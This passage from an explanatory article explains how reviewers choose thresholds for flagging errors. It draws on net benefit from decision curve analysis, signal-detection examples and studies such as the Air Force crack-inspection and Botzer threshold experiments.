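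People who set their own thresholds may also choose different ones. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to find the kind of cracks that form in aircraft wings. Some technicians flagged almost no sound specimens, and others flagged nearly all of them. Missing a crack can kill passengers, which favours a low threshold, but cracks are so rare that a low threshold grounds many sound aircraft. Apparently nobody had told the technicians how to balance these risks. The bases also differed greatly in how well their technicians told cracked specimens from sound ones, so better training would have helped, but it would not by itself have produced a common threshold.

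### Net benefit

Doctors rarely put a price on a missed cancer, but they can often say how many unnecessary procedures they would accept to find one. Medical decision analysis uses this to calculate net benefit, which subtracts the false alarms from the hits at an agreed exchange rate. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, define it, in the notation used here, as

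net benefit = pH − (1 − p)F × w

where w is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. They derive w from a threshold probability, the lowest chance of disease at which a doctor would act. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. The odds are then 1 to 9, so a miss counts as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

If a missed error costs 50 times as much as a false flag, the net benefit per 1,000 outputs is 26 before training, 32 for group A and 36 for group B. This ranking matches the one in the cost table. A net benefit of 32 means the review is worth as much as one that catches 32 errors with no false flags. Accepting every output scores 0 and flagging every output scores 31, so group A barely improves on flagging everything. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*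 treats a classifier as useful only if it beats both of these defaults, and a review process should meet the same standard.

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) includes an example that shows why d′ can't determine which test is more useful. One test finds 50% of cases with a 5% false-alarm rate, and another finds 95% with a 50% false-alarm rate. Both have a d′ of 1.64. When 20% of patients have the disease, the first test is wrong about 14% of patients and the second about 41%. But if a miss is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, the net benefit is 0.098 for the first test and 0.169 for the second. Treating everyone without testing has a net benefit of 0.158, which is better than using the first test but worse than using the second.

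Net benefit can rise solely because reviewers adopt a better threshold, so a rise doesn't show that they learned to discriminate better. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends reporting both the AUC and a measure of usefulness such as net benefit, and the same pair suits a training study. An employer who isn't sure of the cost ratio can calculate net benefit for a range of plausible ratios. Vickers and colleagues plot this as a decision curve and recommend an option if it does best across the whole range. In the cost table, group B does better than group A in every row, while group A's advantage over untrained reviewers depends on the ratio.

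### Cheaper ways to move a threshold

If more flagging is worthwhile, the employer still has to decide whether a course is the best way to get it. In the row where a miss is as bad as 50 false flags, group A's course saves 310 units per 1,000 outputs, or about 52 hours at ten minutes per false flag. Untrained reviewers who moved to the best threshold would save 400 units, or about 67 hours, and the employer could tell them to do so in an email. An instruction is also easier to adjust than a habit learned on a course, because the employer can strengthen, weaken or withdraw it as the relative harm of misses and false flags changes, and can give different instructions for contracts and internal memos.

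Instructions, rewards and stated error rates have all changed how readily people flag problems. In the mammography study mentioned earlier, limits on how many patients radiologists could recall changed their hit and false-alarm rates without any teaching. But people respond better to some kinds of information than to others, as an experiment by Botzer and colleagues illustrates. In it, 72 engineering students ran a simulated production line and chose how suspicious a product had to look before a signal turned red. The students knew the fault rate, which was 15% or 85%, and the penalties, which were 120 points for a miss and 50 for a false alarm, or the reverse.

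| | Best shift in threshold | Actual shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in the fault rate | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Change in the penalties | 1.7 | Less than 0.5 |

The shifts are in the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Students moved the threshold about half as far as they should have for the fault rate, and less than a third as far for the penalties. One group also saw how often red and green signals would each be right at every possible setting. That group came close to the best adjustment for the fault rate, but not for the penalties. The students were setting a machine's threshold rather than their own, so the figures may not apply exactly to reviewers. Still, an employer would probably do better to tell reviewers how common errors are and what share of their flags are right than to explain the costs and leave them to work out a threshold.

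If reviewers rate each output on a scale from "surely sound" to "surely faulty", the employer can choose which ratings lead to action without having to change the reviewers. The employer might act only on "surely faulty" and "probably faulty" ratings for a press release, but on everything except "surely sound" for medical advice. A doubtful output could also go to a second reviewer instead of back to its author, so that a false flag does less harm.

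An instruction to be more suspicious may wear off, reviewers may follow it only partly, and it could fail if they don't believe that errors are common. Practice with many faulty items sometimes shifts reviewers' response bias further than telling them the error rate. A course may then be worth paying for even if it changes only response bias. But the employer should first compare trained reviewers with a group told only to be more suspicious, and count the extra false flags at the error rate of the real work.
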